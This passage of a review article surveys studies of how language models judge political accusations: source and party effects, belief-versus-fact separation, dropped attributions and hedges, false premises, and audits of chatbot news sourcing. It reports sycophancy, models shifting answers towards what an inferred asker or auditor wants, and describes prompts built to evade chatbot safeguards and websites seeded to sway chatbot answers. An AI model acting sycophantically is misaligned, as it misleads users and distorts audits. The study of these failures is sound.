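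All seven models doubted a new claim more when the poster's profile stated that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. Doubt rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points on the six models that used the 100-point scale. The researchers scored the seventh, GPT-4o, by its answer probabilities instead.

This reaction isn't a bias in itself, because someone who has posted falsehoods before is probably more likely to do so again. In the source model used earlier, a bad record lowers r, the probability that the speaker is reliable. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely and an unreliable speaker would make it half the time. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.25 then reduces belief after the claim from 75% to about 63%. The six models on the 100-point scale moved less than that, but they could judge many of these claims partly from their training, and a poster's record should matter less when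 a claim doesn't rest on the poster's word. GPT-4o moved more, by enough to raise a 50% probability of "false" to about 75%, which may be more than two earlier errors justify.

Reacting to a speaker's record would become a bias if a model held past errors against one party's politicians but overlooked the same errors by another's. It would also mislead if fact-checkers had examined one side more closely, since a clean record may only mean that nobody checked. Users may not see the reaction, because when the researchers asked for a one-word verdict, the answers of Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed with the poster's record.

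Gender seems to matter more in another experiment on PolitiFact claims. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) used LIAR, a public collection of these claims, and wrote each speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms. Each of the six models they tested labelled between 10% and 35% of the statements inconsistently across the three forms. Changing from the male to the female form alone flipped 6.5% to 23.6% of labels.

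Gender may not cause all of those flips. Models can change an answer after almost any change in wording, and AlDahoul and Zaki found that training could alter a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as its reaction to a job. A flip rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate for a meaningless change of the same size. But a fact-checker that gives different answers after such a small edit is unreliable, whatever the cause.

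### Nationality, and what people expect a source to say

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The conditions included naming no author and attributing the statement to "a person" or to a person from China, France or the United States.

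When no author was named, agreement averaged above 90%. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest overall drop, at 6 points. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza combined, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. The drop was under 3 points for o3-mini, and Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

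Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples suggests a narrower explanation. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person", and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, therefore suggests that the model was reacting to a mismatch between the source and the opinion. This explains the results on Gaza better than general hostility does, because DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with those statements when they were attributed to a Chinese author and slightly less when they were attributed to an American one.

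Loi tested the idea in a preregistered study, publishing his plan before he collected the data. He presented arguments on opposite sides of three political questions, with each argument appearing under different organisations' names. The table shows the average strength rating, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave two arguments about American AI policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war group, and College Republicans is a conservative student organisation.

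| Argument | Under CODEPINK's name | Under College Republicans' name |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

CODEPINK's score fell sharply only on the argument that people wouldn't expect from it. A general penalty against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between sources also depended on the text, while GPT-4o showed only small gaps. Loi notes that expected position isn't the only possible explanation, since the organisations also differ in fame and expertise.

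Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. When nobody can check a claim directly, who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt named Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. The model explained that someone like Lindner would need strong reasons to change position. Loi thinks such an inference can be legitimate, although a speaker may also make a concession to seem honest.

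He objects that models merge separate questions into one score: whether the source would really have said this, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. An assistant can easily make the same mistake with an official accusation. If a minister unexpectedly accuses a company from an allied country, the surprise is a reason to check the quotation. Once the assistant has confirmed the quotation, the surprise may count in the accusation's favour, because an unreliable official would seldom choose that target. But the surprise doesn't make any published evidence stronger or weaker.

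These ratings measured agreement with opinions or the strength of arguments, so they don't show that a model would call a Chinese official's factual accusation false. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model the same accusation and evidence, attributed to each of several governments. If the model's verdict changed, they would need to check whether the governments' past accuracy justified the difference.

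### Party labels, and gaps that may not be bias

Many people suspect that assistants are harder on one party. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) has the largest set of real verdicts, drawn from 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

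This gap is observational, because the two groups of accounts posted different things. The bots may have treated Republicans unfairly, or Republican posts may have contained more false claims. Users' choices may also have contributed, since people in both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people show the same partisan gap. This makes a real difference in accuracy more plausible, although fact-checkers, panels and bots could share a bias.

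The LIAR collection shows that such a gap can be large even when the model is unbiased. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the statements by Republicans and Democrats that PolitiFact had rated simply true or false.

| Speaker's party | Rated true | Rated false | Share rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 808 | 1,299 | 62% |
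| Democratic | 807 | 633 | 44% |

A model that matched PolitiFact on every statement, without seeing party labels, would call 62% of the Republican statements false and 44% of the Democratic ones. Someone who looked only at its verdicts might mistake the 18-point gap for partisan bias. The table also doesn't show that Republicans in general say more false things, because PolitiFact chose which statements to check, and those choices could make either party look worse.

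To separate bias from accuracy, researchers have to hold the statement fixed. Jeoung and colleagues gave four older models the same statements with and without the speaker's party. Adding the party raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.7% to 69.6% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 64.5% to 59.7%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 7 points on Republican statements and under 2 on Democratic ones. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy didn't change.

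The most dramatic result came from Llama 2 70B, which, with party labels, was 74% accurate on Democratic statements and 57% on Republican ones. But it answered fewer than 2% of the Democratic statements and about 5% of the Republican ones, so we can infer almost nothing about the rest from those figures. Jeoung and colleagues also labeled speakers only with their real party, and they say the experiment doesn't establish cause. Labeling each statement once as a Democrat's and once as a Republican's would have been a better test of partisan treatment.

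AlDahoul and Zaki came closer to testing this in a smaller part of their study. They presented 552 politically neutral claims with the label "Proud Democrat", the label "Proud Republican" or no label. Post-training shifted two models towards doubting the Republican posters more and shifted OLMo-2 32B the other way. The shifts were small, at most about 2.5 percentage points.

A speaker's party label may be a poor reason to doubt them, even if it improves a model's accuracy. If most of the Republican statements in a collection are false, a model can score better on it by doubting every Republican. It would then doubt a careful Republican senator because of other people's errors, and it would do worse on collections with a different balance of true and false statements. A politician's own record is much better evidence, and an assistant can usually look it up.

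In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 posts on X by Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and two opposition leaders, Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal. They removed the leaders' and parties' names from the posts. They then showed each post to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, first with no author and then under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. The model role-played hundreds of invented citizens with different values.

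Naming any leader reduced support for the same text, by 0.10 for Sánchez and for Feijóo and by 0.19 for Abascal, on a scale from −1 to +1. The effect depended on the citizen the model was playing, with left-wing characters penalising Sánchez least and right-wing characters penalising Feijóo least. On posts about corruption, however, every leader's name reduced support among left, centre and right characters. Readers might reasonably discount what politicians say about corruption, since politicians often have something to gain from it. The study measured a character's support for a message, so it can't show whether the model would judge an accusation of corruption to be true.

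The characters' ranking of the leaders matched Spanish opinion polls in every month up to June 2024, when the model's training data ended. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents because the model's information about the politicians was out of date. An assistant that judges an official's credibility from its training data risks the same problem.

### The person asking

A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Developers usually train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training can teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether sycophancy affects the standard way of measuring a model's politics, scoring its answers to a questionnaire.

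Researchers gave political questions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison used 500 survey questions that divide American Democrats and Republicans, and only the introduction changed. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%. The same sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. By the researchers' measure of distance from real survey answers, the shift to the right was about eight times larger than the shift to the left.

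Part of the difference arises because the models started near the Democratic end and had little room to move further. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models started there because they were already adapting to the person they assumed was asking. When asked who was likely to pose such questions, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. They also had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. They named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker gave no introduction, 87% when the asker said they were progressive and 19% when the asker said they were conservative. Telling the models that the asker was an academic studying AI hardly changed their own answers.

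Some models may have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt named nobody. However, what a model reports about an asker's wishes may not be what drives its answer, and the study had no perfectly neutral asker for comparison. The leftward lean under the usual test conditions is real, but a single questionnaire can't separate a model's own tendency from its adjustment to whoever it assumes is testing it.

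Most of these questions asked for opinions, so answers about a factual accusation may shift less. But if one person mentions supporting the president and another mentions opposing him, an assistant might still give them different accounts of how well supported the same accusation is. The assistant can reasonably give each of them different background, but the evidence the official has shown is the same. Tests of how assistants handle accusations should therefore vary the asker as well as the official, and compare how the answers describe the evidence.

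## Do models keep "the minister says it" apart from "it is true"?

An assistant that drops "the minister says" from an accusation endorses the accusation. The assistant also fails if a user asks what the minister said and it answers only that the company is innocent, because that checks the claim without reporting it.

### When a fact-check replaces the report

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test of whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. It has 13 tasks with 1,000 questions each, based on both true and false statements. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true. Others ask only whether somebody believes it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, however absurd X is.

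The 15 models in the first version often got this wrong because they corrected X instead of answering the question. When the belief was false, they answered correctly 54.4% of the time if the user held it and 80.7% if a third person did, as in "James believes that X".

The published version covered 24 models. According to a Nature Asia press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. With third-person beliefs, their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. A minister is a third person, so this is fairly good news for reporting accusations. But the newer models included GPT-4o and early DeepSeek models, which later models have long since replaced.

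Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) repeated the first-person task in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, using 18 expressions of belief and ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones with "I believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. One would expect this reversal if the models were checking the facts, since a user who doubts a false statement is right.

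The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In about 43% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the models checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, answers with a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for answers without one. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed what the user had said when the underlying statement was false.

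| User's wording | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The models could therefore do the task but often answered a different question. All three instructions also reminded them that the question was about the user's stated belief. That may be why even "may check" helped a little, though forbidding the check helped more.

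Newer models weren't always better. When the speaker stated a false belief with "I believe" and the prompt had no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed that the speaker held the belief 97% of the time, while the more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did so 33% of the time. Telling Qwen not to fact-check raised its figure to 96%.

A developer shouldn't forbid fact-checking in an assistant that answers questions about the news, because most users also want to know whether an accusation is true. Telling the assistant to report what the official said first and then assess the evidence would probably work better, but Nguyen and Salim didn't test such an instruction.

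### "Says", "claims" and "alleges"

The 18 expressions did not include "says", "claims" or "alleges". The closest were "I was told" and "I read online", and the models were clearly less accurate with those too when the statement was false. But those expressions describe the user, and KaBLE's third-person results suggest that models would do better with "the minister says". A current assistant can probably answer "Did the minister say this?" correctly whichever verb the article used. The verb may matter more for whether the assistant accepts the accusation as true.

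Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how wording affects whether a model accepts a false statement. They put 3,462 false statements into 19 wordings, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." For that example, they then asked the model whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They counted a model as persuaded only if it got both questions wrong, and they left out facts it didn't already know.

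Across 16 open-weight models, citing an authority was more persuasive than the average wording. "My brother believes" and "might be" were less persuasive, and hearsay ("I've heard that") made no significant difference. The experiment doesn't show that the words "according to" are persuasive by themselves, because the wordings differ in the speaker as well as the grammar, and a reference book is a better source on capital cities than someone's brother. But a news story that begins "According to the Justice Department" combines the phrase with a respected name, so it might lead a model to endorse a claim that the reporter was trying not to endorse.

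The models in this experiment had also learned the right answers beforehand. An assistant reading about a new accusation usually has no earlier information that contradicts it, so the wording may affect the assistant more.

"Says" is still the best verb for the assistant's own answer, for the reasons newsrooms give. "Alleges" also conveys that the accusation is unproven, but these experiments can't show whether it makes a model more careful. "Knows" and "reveals" are poor choices because they imply that the accusation is true. Suzgun and colleagues found that models did not reliably account for the fact that a person can only know something true, so an assistant might mistakenly endorse the accusation by writing "the minister knows that the company did it".

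### What happens inside the model

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) looked for where models separate belief from reality. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one text to another and observed how its answers changed.

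Copying the part that held the colour from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one changed the answer from blue to red. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief had nearly as much control over answers about the real cup, so it seems to store a colour without determining whether the model reports it as a belief or as a fact.

Another part, at the end of the question, determined which colour the model reported. When the researchers copied this part from a text about a different object in a different colour, a model that had been about to give the real colour gave Anna's colour every time, not the colour from the other text. The copied part therefore carried only the choice between belief and reality. A separate part made models switch to the real colour in the same way. Removing the belief part from a model called OLMo-2 7B reduced its accuracy about Anna's belief from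 96% to zero.

If models process accusations in the same way, they store "the company stole the design" as content, and the question determines whether they present it as the minister's claim or as a fact. It would then help users to ask "What did the minister say?" and "Is it true?" separately. When a prompt didn't specify belief or reality ("The cup is"), the models usually gave the real colour. But those texts always stated the real colour, and a news story about an unproven accusation may contain only the minister's version. The experiment doesn't show how a model would answer in that case.

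The detailed results also come from fairly small models reading simple sentences, mostly about colours. The switch to Anna's colour worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" too, but the researchers didn't report a test with "says".

### How summaries lose attribution and doubt

"The agencies say DeepSeek probably distilled Claude" contains an attribution ("the agencies say") and a hedge ("probably"). A summary can leave out either one. "The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude" makes the agencies sound surer than they were. "DeepSeek probably distilled Claude" keeps the doubt but presents the agencies' estimate as the assistant's own.

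*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a typical reporting task, answering questions from up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. In some answers, the tools dropped attributions. They turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and repeated the concerns of people quoted in articles without attributing them. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

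Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Hagar and colleagues did not count lost attributions separately, and one person did all the coding, so the study shows that models sometimes lose attributions, but not how often.

Researchers have better figures on how models drop expressions of doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, this model agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did.

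When models paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote it as a newspaper might report it, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. By the same measure, human-written news about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but this comparison is rough because the human writers may have had more context and different aims.

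Larger models still had the problem. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. When models worked on whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match. But these changes were more one-sided, with increases in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as decreases.

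When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the medical texts repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An accusation can go through similar rewrites when an agency's report becomes a press release, then a news story, then an assistant's summary.

Belem and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. These instructions together reduced the share of changed findings from 64% to 42% in the newspaper task. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but many individual sentences were still wrong. An assistant would probably do better to compare its finished summary with the source and restore any missing "may" or "according to".

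These figures measure changes in certainty in scientific and medical texts. Finding out how often "officials allege" becomes a plain statement would require a test on political news that counts lost attributions separately.

### Questions that assume the accusation is true

Linguists call the assumption behind "Why did the company steal it?" a presupposition. An assistant can accept that assumption without writing "the company stole it".

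Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, 2025) tested this with questions about German politics, such as whether voters had discovered that a party wanted to replace the euro when it didn't. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its answers, rejected it in 38.1% and was vague in the rest. Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. Even when GPT-4o had correctly answered every direct question about a party's position, it consistently rejected the false premise in only about 53% of cases. It also did much better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). The researchers suggest that the model was imitating people's reluctance to contradict each other.

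Newer models that reason in writing before they answer have the same weakness as GPT-4o. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested several of them in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It turned about 13,000 claims into prompts of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the prompt was a demand of the strongest kind.

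For some claims the evidence was mixed, so the right response was to stay neutral. The reasoning models did so only 4% to 18% of the time and usually took a side. These claims are the test's closest match to an unproven accusation, although mixed evidence is different from evidence that nobody outside the government has seen. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning included expressions of uncertainty before the wrong answer.

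Telling an assistant to check every premise can make it reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises usually also reject more true ones, because models tend to reject whatever they can't prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 96% of false premises but accepted 31% of true ones. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it recognised 94% of false premises and accepted 76% of true ones.

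Even a checker with the better result would reject many true premises in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues classified 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. If each question had one premise, a checker with the Wikidata figures would catch 12 of the 13 false ones and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. Such a checker would treat an accusation based on secret evidence as false because it had not been proved.

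An assistant can correct the premise without claiming that the opposite is true. Suppose a minister has accused a company of stealing a design to save money and has shown no evidence. A good answer to "Why did the company steal it?" would be, "The minister says the company stole the design to save development costs, but has published no evidence. The claim is still unproven." Lachenmaier and colleagues likewise counted a model's admission that it didn't know as a proper way to reject a premise.

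If a court has already found that the company stole the design, the assistant can simply answer the question. If public records show that it didn't, the answer should begin by saying so. If the accusation is unproven, the assistant also has to avoid phrases like "the theft" later in its answer, because they would again treat the accusation as fact.

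## How well do assistants source answers about contested political claims?

An assistant can word an accusation carefully and still mislead people if it relies on poor sources. Several organisations have audited chatbots' answers about politics and the news. Their reported failure rates range from 5% to 90%, mainly because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

### Finding the right article

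In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six chatbots answered questions about the day's news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they turned articles from six regional BBC News services into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure or a place. The chatbots could search the web, and a program checked their answers against the articles.

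The chatbots chose the right option 88% of the time on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. But real users don't supply a list of options, and when the researchers removed the options on one later day, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, as judged by three language models.

In 72% of the errors, the chatbot's search had failed, finding either nothing relevant or a different article on the same subject. When a chatbot couldn't find the article containing a quotation, it sometimes reconstructed the quotation from general knowledge of the topic. An assistant that did this with a minister's accusation would attribute to the minister something the minister never said.

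Chatbots were 79% accurate on questions in Hindi and 89–91% accurate in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources sometimes gave different details. A user in India who asks in Hindi about a local official's accusation may therefore get a summary based on English-language sources rather than Hindi news.

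How often an assistant cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third.

Journalists who grade whole answers find more faults. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found significant problems in 45% of answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). An answer could fail even if every fact in it was correct, for instance by presenting a politician's opinion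 as the chatbot's own.

### Repeating false claims

Other audits measure how often chatbots repeat false claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims then in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes how NewsGuard ran an earlier round. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. If NewsGuard used the same method in January, each chatbot gave only 30 answers. A score of 28% would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so small differences between chatbots could be due to chance.

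The average failure rate rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Axios attributed the rise partly to chatbots no longer declining questions about the news. A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so it does well on this measure even though it hasn't helped the user.

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. To pass, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this were "muddled" and counted as failures.

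Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. ChatGPT did better with a question about a petition against Taiwan's president, noting that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Assistants need to trace official accusations to their origin in the same way, since a forged press release can look properly attributed.

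From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. They did this shortly before publishing their own article, so the chatbots couldn't draw on it. They found 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. Full Fact didn't report the total number of questions, so the failure rate is unknown. When the reporters asked again after publication, some models corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact, and others repeated the error.

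Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online. The result doesn't show what answer a user would have got from the website on the first day.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to learn or retrieve. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.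 Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

They took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, but asked all 13 as plain yes-or-no questions. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These criticisms concern the March 2025 report and may not all apply to NewsGuard's later work.

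The type of question alone could produce most of the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 20% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malicious ones. It would score 5% in an audit that used only neutral questions and about 28% in one that used equal numbers of all three types.

| Audit | Chatbots | Type of question | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
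|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Neutral | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Axios on NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 | Neutral, leading and malicious | Giving false information | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | Probably the same three | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | Neutral and leading | Not clearly debunking it | About 25% |

NewsGuard's average also includes less popular chatbots, such as Inflection's, which gave false information 57% of the time in the 2025 round. For someone who asks a popular chatbot a neutral question, 5% is probably closer to the true rate. But 13 questions are a small sample, even though the researchers repeated them.

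Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. Assistants cited Pravda sites almost exclusively when asked about obscure details, such as the number of American laboratories in Armenia, and never when asked about well-known Kremlin claims. Reliable outlets will also have published little about a new official accusation.

Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 30 did not use them to support a false claim. But about a third of those 30 described the matter as "conflicting reports", which is false balance.

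### Websites made to look neutral

Since then, journalists have found sites that seem to have filled such voids on purpose. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* investigation of the Ballot Brief, an AI-written site that one man built to influence chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to the *Post*'s election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established non-profit voter guides, but frequently linked to the site in a second round of tests.

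A network promoting Democrats had similar success. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that about half of ChatGPT's answers about competitive House races cited the network's sites, which looked like local newspapers. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it listed him first and cited the Beacon. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

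These cases suggest that deliberate seeding works when there is little other coverage, a possibility that Alyukov and colleagues had not ruled out. They don't show that either side changed any votes, or that the cited pages were false. The cases also show a limit of attribution, since "According to the Kalamazoo Beacon" names the source correctly, but most readers would still take the Beacon for a newspaper. If an official's allies published an accusation on such a site, an assistant could wrongly treat it as independent corroboration.

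### When a well-sourced answer is still wrong

An answer is grounded if the pages it cites support what it says. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both groundedness and the credibility of the cited sites. They asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, posing either as a user who wanted to check the claim or as one who already believed it. They took most credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. To measure groundedness, they used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each factual statement in the answers with the cited pages.

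| Assistant | Cited sites rated credible | Statements the cited pages supported | Statements that credible pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 85% | 75% |

Few of the other sites were outright unreliable. Low-credibility sites made up at most 2.3% of any assistant's rated sources, though the share was higher on the war in Ukraine. The user's attitude made little difference. The largest change was for GPT-4o, where low-credibility sites rose from 1.8% of sources for doubters to 2.7% for believers, a difference within the margin of error.

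A serious flaw in these measures is that they can reward an assistant for endorsing an official's unproven accusation. Vykopal and colleagues rated government websites as credible, so if an assistant wrote "the company bribed inspectors" and linked to a ministry's press release making that charge, the statement would count as grounded in a credible source. An assistant that wrote "the ministry says the company bribed inspectors" might get no credit, because the researchers put statements that attribute a claim to somebody else in a separate category and left them out of the check.

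Forum AI, a start-up led by the former Meta executive Campbell Brown, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, and counted some citations as failures even if the answer was otherwise sound. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

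35% of the answers on foreign policy cited outlets controlled by a foreign state, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Forum AI says the chatbots treated these outlets as reliable. A chatbot shouldn't use RT to establish who bombed a building, but if US officials accuse a Chinese company, *Global Times* may be the right source for the Chinese government's denial. Counting citations doesn't separate these two uses.

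### Copying the fact-checker's answer

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether better reasoning or web search makes chatbots reliable judges of political claims. They gave 15 models about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or a seventh, "Not enough information".

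They scored the models with a measure called F1. For a label such as "False", precision is the share of the model's "False" verdicts that match PolitiFact's. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's "False" claims that the model labelled correctly. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

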